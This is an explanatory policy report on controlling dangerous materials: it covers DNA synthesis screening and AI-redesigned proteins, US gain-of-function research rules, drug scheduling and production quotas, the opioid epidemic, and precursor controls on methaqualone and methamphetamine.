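AI has made it harder for screening software to recognise dangerous sequences. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported in *Science* that existing tools could miss harmful proteins redesigned by AI, because the new versions were no longer similar enough to the known ones. The team worked only on computers, so the study does not show how many of the redesigned proteins would have functioned.

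The researchers told the software's developers before publishing, and the developers issued updates. The updated tools caught about 97 percent of the versions judged most likely to work. A follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026), found that two of four updated tools also reliably recognised short fragments, and that further upgrades improved the other two. The journal let the team keep its most sensitive data with an outside organisation that vets researchers who ask for it, which is a form of structured access.

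A list of pathogens can stay useful for years, but a screening tool needs regular testing against new design methods. NIST is now responsible for that testing, although NTI notes that NIST's duties depend on available funding.

### How firm is the new bottleneck?

*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports that the consortium has 36 member companies with about 80 percent of the world market. Market share is the usual measure of coverage, but it reflects where ordinary customers shop, and someone with bad intentions has every reason to look for a supplier in the other 20 percent.

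A company that screens orders can also miss the sequences it is looking for. In a test published in 2024, MIT researchers obtained fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 36 of the 38 suppliers they tried. The fragments were not a complete virus, but the result is strong evidence that a promise to screen was not enough at the time. It is also the best argument for having NIST test the software and the suppliers.

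The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio has set targets that suggest how much work remains. It wants more than 80 percent of companies selling DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). This target counts companies instead of sales, so a small supplier matters as much as a large one. Sentinel Bio also wants 90 percent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and legitimate customers to still be able to get DNA cheaply and easily.

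American rules could affect suppliers well beyond the United States. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, and that rules for the US market could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide, because foreign suppliers would comply to keep American customers. That estimate assumes the rules cover the whole US market, but the November policy covers only buyers with federal funding, so a supplier that sells only to private companies can ignore it.

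*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises further gaps described by experts quoted in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned about orders split among several suppliers. Twenty-two years earlier, Church had proposed a clearinghouse to catch such orders. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter pathogens without ordering DNA from scratch. Both still considered screening worthwhile.

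Controls on synthetic DNA are therefore looser than the select-agent rules. The select-agent rules apply regardless of who funds the work, and violators can go to prison, while the main penalty under the DNA policy is the loss of federal funding. DNA suppliers also have far more customers than there are registered laboratories, and they have to judge many of them from an order form.

Congress could close the largest gap by extending screening to private customers, as bills in both chambers would do. NTI wants lawmakers to combine the bills. It has campaigned for screening for years, but major American suppliers also support a law for the whole market, partly because companies that screen now compete with others that save money by not doing so. Mehta and Hopkins caution that a badly designed law could protect large suppliers from competition, since they can afford compliance more easily than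 small ones. Two non-profit projects already offer free screening software, which makes that less likely.

### Rules on the experiments themselves

DNA screening controls how scientists get genetic material. US policy has separately tried to control research on pathogens they already hold lawfully, especially gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability.

The dispute began in 2011 with two government-funded studies of whether the H5N1 bird flu virus could become transmissible between mammals. About 60 percent of people with confirmed infections had died, but the virus did not spread easily from person to person. Supporters said the work would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in the wild virus. Opponents feared that an altered virus might escape or that the published results might help someone misuse it.

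The government responded in 2012 with a policy on "dual use research of concern", which required funding agencies to look for projects that could easily be misused. It extended the policy to universities in 2014. In October 2014, after unrelated accidents at government laboratories, it paused funding for some experiments on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) reports that the infectious-disease institute of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) sent 18 letters about the pause to 14 institutions. A 2017 policy replaced the pause with case-by-case review, but only the health department ever set up a review process. In 2024 officials merged these policies into one that was due to take effect in May 2025.

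On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research and to write a new policy within 120 days. NIH suspended 40 projects. The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 but leaves the select-agent rules unchanged.

The new policy covers any biological agent, whereas the earlier ones relied on lists of pathogens or on their potential to cause a pandemic. It bans federal funding for research that could have "significant negative societal consequences" and that aims at any of seven outcomes or runs a substantial risk of producing one. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and enabling it to infect new hosts. Another is recreating an extinct agent, so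 a repeat of the 1918 influenza reconstruction would probably be ineligible for federal money.

Projects that might fall under the ban go to a single independent review body, which should normally answer within 90 days. Under the 2017 policy, reviewers could support a risky project if its benefits justified the danger. The new reviewers are supposed to ensure that a project is not dangerous gain-of-function research. But a footnote says that benefits such as new medicines should be weighed against the possible harm. The policy does not explain to what extent a large benefit can justify a project that would otherwise be banned.

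The review body was due by 18 October 2026 and the agencies' guidance by 17 November. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to create their own review committees. The 2025 suspensions continue until the guidance and the review process are in place.

The ban applies only to federal money. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that private organisations carry out a quarter of US research on human pathogens. A university with federal life-science funding must report risky work even when others pay for it, but the government only encourages a company without such funding to follow the same procedures. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take a new law.

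### Public-health research against tighter control

People who want tighter rules argue that a single escape could start a pandemic among people who never agreed to the risk. They think scientists can prepare for new diseases more safely, for example by developing vaccines that work against many strains. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH welcomed the policy as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

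The American Society for Microbiology said the policy's broad categories would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer laboratories and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Researchers also say knowing which mutations matter helps officials choose which vaccine strains to prepare and stockpile.

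There is little good evidence on the risks or benefits of altering pathogens. The US has no single register of laboratory accidents, so nobody can say how often an altered pathogen might escape. The benefits are just as hard to measure, because a vaccine usually draws on many studies and might have been developed without the riskiest one.

Some supporters of stricter control have criticized this policy. The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long called for stricter control, but he thinks this policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Gronvall, who supports DNA screening, believes the policy will scare scientists away from infectious-disease research in general. About half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which is a poor fit for a policy aimed at catastrophic outbreaks because it spreads slowly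 and is usually treatable, though drug-resistant strains are a serious danger.

The wording leaves many routine experiments in doubt. For example, scientists often adapt a human virus to infect mice so that they can test a vaccine. This changes which hosts the virus can infect, one of the seven outcomes, so whether the project can go ahead depends on whether someone thinks it could cause significant harm. The scientist and the university make that judgement first. If they wrongly clear a project, the university can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life-science grants for up to five years, whereas if they are too cautious, they lose one experiment. Many universities will probably choose caution, and some useful work will stop even though no official has banned it.

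## Controlled drugs: sorting substances into schedules and rationing supply

Fewer than 9,000 people in the United States have approval to handle select agents. About two million doctors, pharmacies, companies and others hold a federal registration for controlled drugs, and a patient needs only a prescription to get them. No government could investigate everyone in a system this large, so drug control relies on sorting substances by risk, limiting how much factories make, and recording each transfer.

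### From a dollar tax to three treaties

The Harrison Narcotics Tax Act of 1914 required anyone who made, imported, sold or dispensed opium, cocaine or their derivatives to register with the tax authorities and pay a dollar a year. Registered people could transfer the drugs to each other only with an official order form, and both sides had to keep a copy for two years. Patients could still get the drugs from a doctor, and weak preparations such as some cough syrups stayed on open sale.

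The Harrison Act let doctors supply narcotics in the course of their "professional practice" but did not define that term. Treasury agents held that it did not cover keeping an addicted patient supplied, and in 1919 the Supreme Court agreed. Doctors who continued risked prison, and the clinics that had opened for these patients soon closed. The licensing law had become close to a ban for people with an addiction, although Congress had not changed the clause on doctors.

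The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 replaced several earlier treaties and now binds nearly every country. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) carries out most of the convention's requirements in the United States, and DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) lists them article by article. Governments must limit the drugs to medical and scientific purposes, license the companies that make and trade them, and require prescriptions. Each import or export needs its own permit, and everyone in the lawful supply chain must keep records for two years.

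Governments also have to tell the International Narcotics Control Board, a panel of 13 experts based in Vienna, how much of each drug they expect to need in the coming year. The Board publishes these estimates, and exporting countries must not knowingly ship more than a buyer's estimate allows. If a country estimates that it will need to import 500 kg of morphine and has imported 480 kg by October, a foreign supplier could get a permit to send another 20 kg. The supplier could get a permit for 50 kg only if the country first sent the Board a higher estimate. Afterwards, governments report how much they made, traded, used and seized.

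The Board has no inspectors like the IAEA's and relies largely on governments' own figures. It can spot trade that exceeds a declared need, but it has less power over a government that understates its need, which is one reason for morphine shortages in poor countries.

The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances extended control to drugs such as LSD, amphetamines and sedatives. It set lighter rules for many of them and did not require governments to submit estimates. The 1988 convention dealt mainly with crime. It required governments to outlaw trafficking and money laundering, and to monitor chemicals used to make drugs, including the pseudoephedrine in cold medicine.

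### Five schedules and eight factors

Congress passed the Controlled Substances Act in 1970, partly to carry out the 1961 treaty. The Act sorts drugs into five schedules:

| Schedule | Main legal tests | Examples | Some of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | High potential for abuse; no accepted medical use; no accepted safety | Heroin, LSD | Production quota; research use only |
| II | High potential for abuse; accepted medical use; risk of severe dependence | Oxycodone, fentanyl, cocaine | Production quota; a new prescription each time |
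| III | Less potential for abuse than I and II; accepted medical use | Ketamine, testosterone | Up to five refills in six months |
| IV | Low potential for abuse relative to III; accepted medical use | Diazepam, zolpidem, tramadol | Up to five refills in six months |
| V | Low potential for abuse relative to IV; accepted medical use | Low-dose codeine cough medicine | Refills as the prescriber allows |

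Officials normally consider eight factors before adding, moving or removing a drug. They look at its potential for abuse, its history and current pattern of abuse, how widespread and serious the abuse is, and the risk to public health. They also look at the evidence on how the drug acts in the body, the state of scientific knowledge about it, whether it causes dependence, and whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already on the list.

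Congress divided scheduling decisions between two departments. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) evaluates the science and recommends a schedule. DEA, part of the Justice Department, makes the final decision, but it must accept HHS's scientific and medical findings and cannot control a drug if HHS recommends against it.

Marks (2025), in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*, argues that the separation of scheduling powers has collapsed and that law-enforcement officials now make judgements Congress gave to health experts. A count by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), seems to contradict this. DEA was aligned with HHS in all 84 cases that reached a final decision, according to Hasse (2026), in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*. But the count leaves out cases that never reached a decision, and a drug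 stays in its existing schedule while its case is undecided.

### One tablet, from poppy to patient

Oxycodone is made from an extract of poppies grown abroad. A registered company imports the extract under a permit for that shipment, and the exporting and importing governments both include the quantity in their reports to the International Narcotics Control Board in Vienna.

A chemical manufacturer turns the extract into oxycodone powder. It needs a DEA registration, which costs $3,699 a year, and its own share of the national quota, which it applies for on Form 189. Another registered manufacturer presses the powder into tablets. To buy the powder, it needs a procurement quota, which it applies for on Form 250. It orders the powder on Form 222, a descendant of the Harrison Act's order form, and certifies that the order fits within its remaining quota.

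A wholesaler then buys the tablet on another Form 222 and reports the transfer to ARCOS, DEA's database of sales. Wholesalers must also report suspicious orders, such as those far larger than a pharmacy usually places. The pharmacy has its own registration and also uses a Form 222 to order. It must count its stock at least every two years.

The doctor also needs a registration, which costs $888 for three years and requires a state licence. A prescription must serve a legitimate medical purpose, and the pharmacist shares responsibility for checking that it does. When the pharmacist hands over the tablet, state law requires the pharmacy to report the patient, prescriber, drug and dose to a state database. That is usually the last record, and nobody counts the tablets a patient keeps at home.

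These records can show where a tablet went missing between two licensed holders. They are less useful against a doctor who writes prescriptions for anyone who pays, because each form looks correct on its own and officials have to notice the pattern across many prescriptions.

### How a quota is calculated

DEA limits national production of each drug in Schedules I and II through an aggregate production quota. DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) set the 2026 quota for oxycodone for sale at 50,237,652 grams, or about 50 tonnes. According to the notice of proposed quotas in the Federal Register (2025), officials consider an FDA forecast of medical use, recent sales, existing stocks, manufacturers' requests, export needs and diversion.

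Each manufacturer then gets a share based on its own expected sales, with an adjustment for stock. In simplified form:

manufacturer's quota = expected sales + (permitted reserve − stock at the end of this year)

The permitted reserve is 40 percent of sales. Suppose a company expects to sell 1,000 kg next year and will finish this year with 350 kg in stock. It may hold a reserve of 400 kg, so its quota is 1,000 + (400 − 350) = 1,050 kg. If it forecasts sales of 1,200 kg instead, the reserve rises to 480 kg and the quota to 1,200 + (480 − 350) = 1,330 kg. An extra 200 kg of forecast sales therefore raises the quota by 280 kg.

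If the forecast was an honest mistake and the company sells only 1,000 kg, it finishes the year with 680 kg in stock. If its next forecast is accurate, its quota for the following year is 720 kg, which corrects the error. But if the company sells the extra 200 kg to pharmacies that supply dealers, those sales look like ordinary demand and appear to justify another forecast of 1,200 kg. Quotas can therefore rise along with diversion, as they did during the opioid epidemic.

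Since 2018 the law has required DEA to estimate the diversion of five opioids and reduce their quotas accordingly. The estimate for oxycodone in 2026 was 346,797 grams, about 0.7 percent of the quota. DEA derived most of this estimate from state prescription databases. It forecast the share of people who would show at least one of three warning signs: opioids from three or more prescribers within 90 days, a very high daily dose, or payment in cash. It multiplied this share by forecast national sales, then added thefts and losses from the supply chain.

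The method could err in either direction. Patients told DEA that someone may see three prescribers because a doctor retired, or pay cash after losing insurance. DEA replied that such cases would be few. The notice also describes calculating the share from the states' whole population, most of whom take no oxycodone, which would understate it. If five people in 100 have a prescription for the drug and one of those five has a suspicious one, the share is 1% of the population but 20% of patients.

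DEA can also change a quota after proposing or setting it. *DEA Cuts Oxycodone Supply, But Raises Production of Morphine in Surprise Move* (Anson, 2026) reports that the agency proposed a small cut to the 2026 morphine quota, then raised the quota by 10.5 percent. It cut the oxycodone quota by more than 6 percent. In November 2026, DEA used a provision meant for shortages to adjust that year's quotas for several stimulants and the opioid hydromorphone.

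### Adding new drugs quickly

An underground chemist can change a few atoms in a banned drug and sell a product that isn't on any schedule. A 1986 law lets prosecutors treat a chemically similar drug as a Schedule I drug, but they have to argue in court each time that the two are similar. A full scheduling review can take years.

DEA can therefore place a drug in Schedule I temporarily, for two years with a possible third, after 30 days' notice. It must find that this is necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, but it has to consider only three of the eight factors: the history and pattern of abuse, the extent of abuse, and the risk to public health. In August and October 2025, DEA used this power on nine nitazenes, a family of strong synthetic opioids. Each has a 2026 quota of 30 grams, enough for research and reference samples but not for a medicine.

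When drugs are listed one at a time, chemists can still make variants that aren't on the list yet. In February 2018 DEA temporarily put a whole class of fentanyl-related compounds in Schedule I. The rule covers compounds that result from five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule, including those nobody has made yet. Congress extended the measure several times, and the HALT Fentanyl Act made it permanent in July 2025.

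Critics object that the rule treats compounds as dangerous before anyone has tested them, and that some may be harmless or even useful as overdose antidotes. The 2025 Act partly addressed this objection by making it easier for some scientists to register for research on Schedule I drugs.

Fewer new fentanyl variants appeared after 2018, as supporters had hoped, but China controlled the class in 2019, so it is hard to tell which measure worked. Ordinary fentanyl, already in Schedule II, was also cheap enough that traffickers had little need for variants, and deaths from it kept rising for several years.

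The class-wide rule does not cover nitazenes because they have a different structure. It also did not end the need for emergency orders. DEA temporarily listed four more synthetic opioids in August 2026, and in October it proposed doing the same for concentrated forms of two opioid-like compounds related to kratom, a plant widely sold as a supplement.

### Cannabis: 56 years in Schedule I

Moving a drug to a less restrictive schedule usually takes much longer than adding one to the schedules, and cannabis has been the hardest case. Small changes do happen. In August 2026 the DEA proposed moving three sleep medicines from Schedule IV to Schedule V.

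Congress put cannabis in Schedule I in 1970 while a commission studied it. In 1972 the commission recommended ending criminal penalties for possessing small amounts, but President Nixon rejected the advice. Campaigners filed the first petition to reschedule the drug that year. A DEA judge recommended Schedule II in 1988, but the head of the agency refused. The DEA took "accepted medical use" to require, among other things, well-controlled trials showing that the drug worked and a known and reproducible chemistry, which a plant that varies from one grower to the next could hardly have.

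Meanwhile the states built their own systems. California allowed medical use in 1996, and DEA counts 40 states that now license it. About half the states also let adults buy cannabis without a medical reason. State regulators license growers and shops and track their stock, so these systems are structured access too, though federal law treated all of this trade as illegal. DEA's 2026 production quota for cannabis was 6,675 kg, while state-licensed growers produce thousands of tonnes a year. The federal route covered less than 1 percent of production even though the federal law was fully in force.

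In August 2023 HHS recommended moving marijuana to Schedule III. It applied a looser test of medical use, based on whether health professionals already used the drug widely under state programmes and whether some credible science supported those uses. Kreit (2026), in *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act*, explains that the Act does not define its tests and describes a significant divide within the government over how to read them. If the looser reading survives, it could make it easier to move other drugs out of Schedule I. The Justice Department proposed moving marijuana to Schedule III in May 2024, but the required hearing stalled.

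President Trump issued an executive order on medical cannabis research in December 2025. In April 2026 the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, moved FDA-approved cannabis products and cannabis covered by a state medical licence to Schedule III with immediate effect. He relied on a clause that lets the attorney general choose whichever schedule best carries out a treaty, without the usual findings or hearing. This let him loosen control quickly, even though the treaty was meant to restrict cannabis.

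The treaty also requires a government agency to buy the cannabis crop. Under the April order, a registered grower sells its harvest to DEA at a nominal price and buys it back at the same price plus a fee. DEA must have access to the storeroom until the sale is complete.

The order otherwise relies heavily on the states. DEA accepts a state's security rules, and a patient's state certificate replaces a prescription. Licensed medical businesses escape a tax rule that stops sellers of Schedule I and II drugs from deducting ordinary expenses. These businesses must still register with DEA, and those that applied within 60 days could keep trading while they waited. Jackson (2026) argues in *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended*, written just after a 29 November deadline for early applicants, that the federal rules make sense for a pharmaceutical drug but that cannabis isn't one.

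Blanche also withdrew the 2024 proposal and started a new process to move the rest of the plant to Schedule III. The hearing was to begin on 29 June (Justice Department, 2026). This time DEA argued for the change. Its closing brief urged the judge, Derek Julius, to recommend Schedule III and attacked the credibility of nearly every opposing witness (Hasse, 2026, *Marijuana Rescheduling*). Opponents disputed the looser test of medical use, but a DEA lawyer said they could not challenge it in an agency hearing (Law360, *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard*).

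On 29 September Julius paused the case because of the GAO report, which had found gaps in the scheduling process but made no finding about cannabis. He later refused to reopen the hearing but let the parties file more briefs, according to *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) by NORML, which campaigns for legal cannabis. Angell (2026) reports in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* that the parties had filed their final briefs by 6 November. As of early December, Julius had not yet issued his recommendation to DEA, which will make the final decision.

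For now, the same cannabis is in Schedule III if a licensed medical dispensary sells it and in Schedule I if a recreational shop does. Moving all cannabis to Schedule III would not make recreational shops legal under federal law, because the Act allows Schedule III drugs only for medical and research purposes. Opponents have asked a federal court to review the April order.

In 2018 Congress removed hemp from the Controlled Substances Act, defining it as cannabis with very little delta-9-THC, the plant's main intoxicating compound. Companies then sold intoxicating products made with other forms of THC, which the definition did not limit. Congress later passed a stricter definition, based on total THC, to take effect on 12 November 2026.

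### Do schedules follow harm?

In 2010 the British psychiatrist David Nutt and two colleagues published *Drug harms in the UK* in *The Lancet*. The government had dismissed Nutt as its chief drugs adviser the year before. A panel of experts scored 20 drugs on 16 kinds of harm, nine to the user and seven to other people, then weighted and combined the scores into a total out of 100 for each drug. Alcohol scored highest at 72, followed by heroin at 55 and crack cocaine at 54. Cannabis scored 20, ketamine 15 and LSD 7. The scores barely correlated with the drugs' classes in British law.

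The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) also found that harm rankings often do not match the schedules. It compared cannabis with other drugs on measures such as overdose deaths and hospital visits. Cannabis was among the lowest on many of them, while heroin, oxycodone and cocaine were typically among the highest, although these three are not all in the same schedule. HHS noted that drugs act differently, different groups use them, and the ranking changes with the measure.

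Defenders of scheduling reply that the law was never meant to rank drugs by harm. US law considers potential for abuse and medical use separately. Fentanyl is far stronger than heroin but belongs in Schedule II because surgeons need it. British doctors can prescribe heroin for severe pain, so countries can differ on whether the same drug has a medical use.

The ranking also has a weakness, because a drug's harm to society depends on how many people use it and under what laws. Alcohol scores highly partly because it is legal and popular, and LSD's low score does not show how much harm it would do if supermarkets sold it.

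These replies explain much of the mismatch, but not why the US Act exempts alcohol and tobacco by name. They also don't justify basing criminal penalties on the schedules. Someone who sells a small amount of LSD faces up to 20 years in federal prison, compared with up to 10 for ketamine, which Nutt's panel considered about twice as harmful. Ketamine's value as an anaesthetic is a good reason to let doctors use it, but not to give a nightclub dealer a lighter sentence.

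## How drug controls leaked and how they tightened

Between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, drug control drifted toward free release for some drugs and toward prohibition for others. Licensed American companies, doctors and pharmacies supplied more and more opioid painkillers, and many of the pills reached people who misused or sold them. Meanwhile, cancer patients in many poor countries could not get morphine, although their governments had signed the same drug treaties as the United States. Research on psychedelic drugs, which had almost stopped in the 1970s, was only slowly resuming.

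### Billions of pills through licensed channels

Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone, in 1996. A pill swallowed whole relieved pain for 12 hours, but crushing it released the entire dose at once. The company promoted it for many kinds of long-term pain, and prescriptions for pain unrelated to cancer rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002. In 2007 Purdue and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug.

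DEA's ARCOS database recorded where the pills went, but the records became public only in 2019, after the *Washington Post* and a West Virginia newspaper publisher won access in court. The *Post* counted 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills from 2006 to 2012, or about 35 a year for every person in the country. Some places received far more. One pharmacy in Kermit, a West Virginia town of about 400 people, received nearly nine million hydrocodone pills in two years.

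Production quotas did not stop the growth, because DEA bases them largely on expected sales. The Justice Department's internal watchdog traced the oxycodone quota in DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019). With the 2026 quota added, the national limits were:

| Year | Oxycodone quota (kg) |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 34,482 |
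| 2013 | 153,750 |
| 2016 | 139,150 |
| 2017 | 101,500 |
| 2018 | 95,692 |
| 2026 | 50,238 |

The national oxycodone quota grew to about four and a half times its 2002 level, then fell to a third of its peak. The DEA tried to hold it down in 2002 by allowing Purdue less oxycodone than the company had asked for, but it raised the quota again in the following years. Officials said it was hard to set a quota that would limit abuse without leaving patients short. The rules already let them consider "any relevant factor", so they did not need a new law to take overdoses into account.

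### Why the regulator did not act

The Inspector General concluded that DEA had been slow to respond and had not used its powers and data. Much of the problem was how easily people could get a registration. DEA had 1.7 million registrants and rarely investigated doctors or pharmacies before approving them. If an applicant with a valid state licence denied any past misconduct, DEA normally accepted the denial. Someone who lost a registration could apply for a new one the next day. One dentist with a 25-year history of substance abuse had surrendered his registration twice, and DEA gave it back because its lawyers considered his offences too old to justify a refusal.

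DEA's data were also poor. Most wholesalers sent their reports of suspicious orders to local DEA offices, which never entered them in the national database. That database contained reports from only eight of roughly 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. When the Inspector General's staff asked for the other reports, DEA could not find them. Some companies sent their ARCOS data only quarterly, so officials often waited a year for complete data. DEA stopped using a database of medical examiners' reports in 2007, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply* (2019).

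Headquarters judged local offices by whether they completed a fixed programme of routine inspections, which left investigators little time for pharmacies they suspected. One manager's team secured the surrender of 134 registrations in a campaign against pharmacies dispensing large amounts of pills. She felt her superiors did not appreciate the work and just wanted the scheduled inspections done.

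DEA's strongest enforcement tool was the immediate suspension order, which stops a company or doctor from handling controlled drugs while the case continues. DEA issued 59 of these orders in the 2011 fiscal year and only five in 2015. Part of the fall followed the end of two large operations against Florida "pill mills", clinics that sold prescriptions with little or no medical examination. But DEA's lawyers also became more cautious after a federal judge criticised their evidence against the wholesaler Cardinal Health in 2012, and they got on badly with the investigators. Congress made suspension orders harder to obtain in 2016, after most of the decline had already happened.

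An inspector general's report concentrates on the agency it reviews, but DEA did not write the prescriptions or approve OxyContin's label, which at first falsely implied a lower risk of abuse. Axios' *DOJ watchdog slams DEA for approving large surge in opioid production* (2019) reports that drug companies defended themselves in court by pointing out that they had stayed within DEA's limits. But a quota covers the whole country, while a wholesaler could see that a small-town pharmacy was ordering millions of pills. The three largest wholesalers and the manufacturer Johnson & Johnson later agreed to pay up to $26 billion to settle claims by states and local governments.

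The controls then tightened quickly. Opioid prescriptions fell by more than 36 percent between January 2017 and August 2019. A 2018 law requires DEA to reduce opioid quotas to allow for diversion but, as DEA noted, does not require it to raise them if patients run short. Some doctors cut off patients who had taken opioids for years, and in 2019 the FDA warned that stopping suddenly could lead to severe withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide.

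### Crush-resistant pills and the move to heroin

In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original OxyContin and replaced it with a version that was hard to crush or dissolve. Patients could still take it as before, but people who wanted to snort or inject it mostly could not. In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) studied how those people responded.

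A simple comparison of deaths before and after 2010 would not settle the question, because heroin prices, policing and state laws were changing too. Alpert and colleagues therefore compared states. National surveys from 2004 to 2009 showed that 0.26 percent of people in Illinois misused OxyContin in a year, compared with 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. If the new pill pushed people toward heroin, heroin deaths should have risen more in Rhode Island. In simplified form, their model was:

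heroin deaths in a state and year = the state's usual level + the national change that year + effect × the state's earlier OxyContin misuse

The model estimates a separate effect of misuse on heroin deaths for every year. If heroin had become cheaper everywhere, the national term would capture the change. The effect was close to zero in every year before the reformulation, so heroin deaths had followed similar trends in states with high and low misuse. After the reformulation, the effect grew through 2013.

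By 2013, each extra percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse meant about 2.2 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. That comes to about two more deaths per 100,000 in Rhode Island than in Illinois, when the average before the change was about one. The estimate rose to 2.8 when Alpert and colleagues accounted for each state's population and economy. It also held up when they left out Florida, where the police were closing pill mills. Misuse of painkillers in general, unlike misuse of OxyContin, did not predict the rise in heroin deaths.

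The new pill reduced OxyContin misuse, most of all in states where misuse had been common. But the study found no overall change in overdose deaths, because a rise in heroin deaths roughly cancelled out any fall in painkiller deaths. The size of that fall is uncertain, since painkiller deaths were already rising faster in the high-misuse states, which makes the pill's effect harder to isolate.

Alpert and colleagues also calculate that the reformulation may explain up to 80 percent of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. This estimate is much less certain than the comparison between states, because it applies the differences between states to the whole nation. Other researchers object that heroin use was already rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues reply that the earlier rise was slight and does not explain why deaths suddenly accelerated that year.

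Defenders of the new pill can also argue that it mainly helped people who had not yet started crushing OxyContin and never would. A study of deaths over three years would mostly miss that benefit. Reformers take the result as a reason to offer treatment before cutting off a drug. In one survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment programmes, about 23 percent had switched to heroin after the change and only 3 percent had stopped taking drugs.

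### Fentanyl replaces heroin

Heroin was a substitute that still had to be made from poppies. From about 2013, traffickers increasingly replaced it with illicit fentanyl, which chemists make from industrial chemicals. Fentanyl is so strong that a small parcel can supply thousands of doses. Officers at US border crossings seized 4,600 kg of it in 2021, about 17 times as much as in 2016, according to official figures in Drug Policy Facts' *Methamphetamine and Amphetamine-Type Stimulants*.

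Deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, rose by an average of 71 percent a year from 2013 to 2017. The Inspector General's report wrongly applies this figure to all opioid deaths. Growth that fast would put the overall opioid death rate in 2013 at under 2 per 100,000, but the same report shows a rate of nearly 3 in 2000 that rose from then on.

Drug overdoses killed nearly 108,000 Americans in 2022 and about 79,000 in 2024. Some 48,000 of the 2024 deaths involved synthetic opioids. Researchers disagree about how much of the decline is due to naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, and how much is due to weaker fentanyl or to the fact that so many of the people most at risk had already died.

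DEA expects less than 1 percent of the 2026 oxycodone quota to leak, so the licensed supply looks well controlled. But the controls probably cover a smaller share of all opioid use than they did in 2010, because many people who once misused pharmacy pills, or would have, now buy from traffickers. Fentanyl buyers also cannot tell what dose they are getting, as they could from a pharmacy label.

### How methaqualone disappeared from America

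Controlling a bottleneck worked much better with methaqualone, a sleeping pill sold as Quaalude. In 1981 the DEA ranked its abuse second only to that of marijuana. *The Quaalude Lesson*, from the documentary series Frontline, reports an estimate that 80 to 90 percent of the world's production went to the illegal market.

Gene Haislip, a senior DEA official, noticed that his agency had seized about seven tons of methaqualone pills in a few weeks, as much as American manufacturers made in a year. The pills were counterfeits from Colombia, which did not produce the drug. Haislip traced the powder through shipping papers to a factory in Hungary and took the evidence to Budapest. He told Frontline that after three days the Hungarian government agreed to stop all exports and recalled a shipment that had already reached Switzerland. He then did the same with West Germany, Austria and China, and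 the Colombians ran out of powder to press into pills.

Congress banned Quaalude in 1984, which affected only one manufacturer. Doctors had mostly turned to other sleeping pills by then, partly because of Quaalude's reputation, so few patients lost a drug they were using.

The American success did not extend worldwide. Methaqualone is still widely used in South Africa, where people smoke it with cannabis. The Institute for Security Studies, a South African research organisation, reports that most of it comes from India and China, that secret local laboratories make some too, and that the drug is fairly simple to make. A determined trafficker could therefore have found another source for the United States, so American users' willingness to switch to other drugs probably helped as much as the shortage of powder.

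### Why the same method failed against methamphetamine

Methamphetamine seemed to have the same weakness. Its makers needed ephedrine or its close relative pseudoephedrine, and according to Frontline's *timeline*, the American drug industry bought its supply of both from nine factories abroad. In 1986 Haislip drafted a law to make sellers keep records. But pseudoephedrine was also the active ingredient in cold medicines with a $3 billion market, and the manufacturers lobbied against him. The law Congress passed in 1988 covered the powder and exempted finished pills.

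Traffickers used that exemption and then each later one. They switched to ephedrine pills, and then to pseudoephedrine pills when Congress regulated ephedrine pills. A 1996 law covered pseudoephedrine but exempted medicines in foil blister packs, which lawmakers thought would be too tedious to open in bulk. Within three years police were finding the packs in 47 percent of the laboratories they seized. Thousands of sham companies applied for licences to sell the pills, and DEA had so few staff that it issued temporary permits. After DEA closed the sham companies, traffickers bought from Canada, and after Canada tightened its rules, production grew in Mexico. In 2004 Mexico legally imported 224 tons of pseudoephedrine, about twice what its cold sufferers needed.

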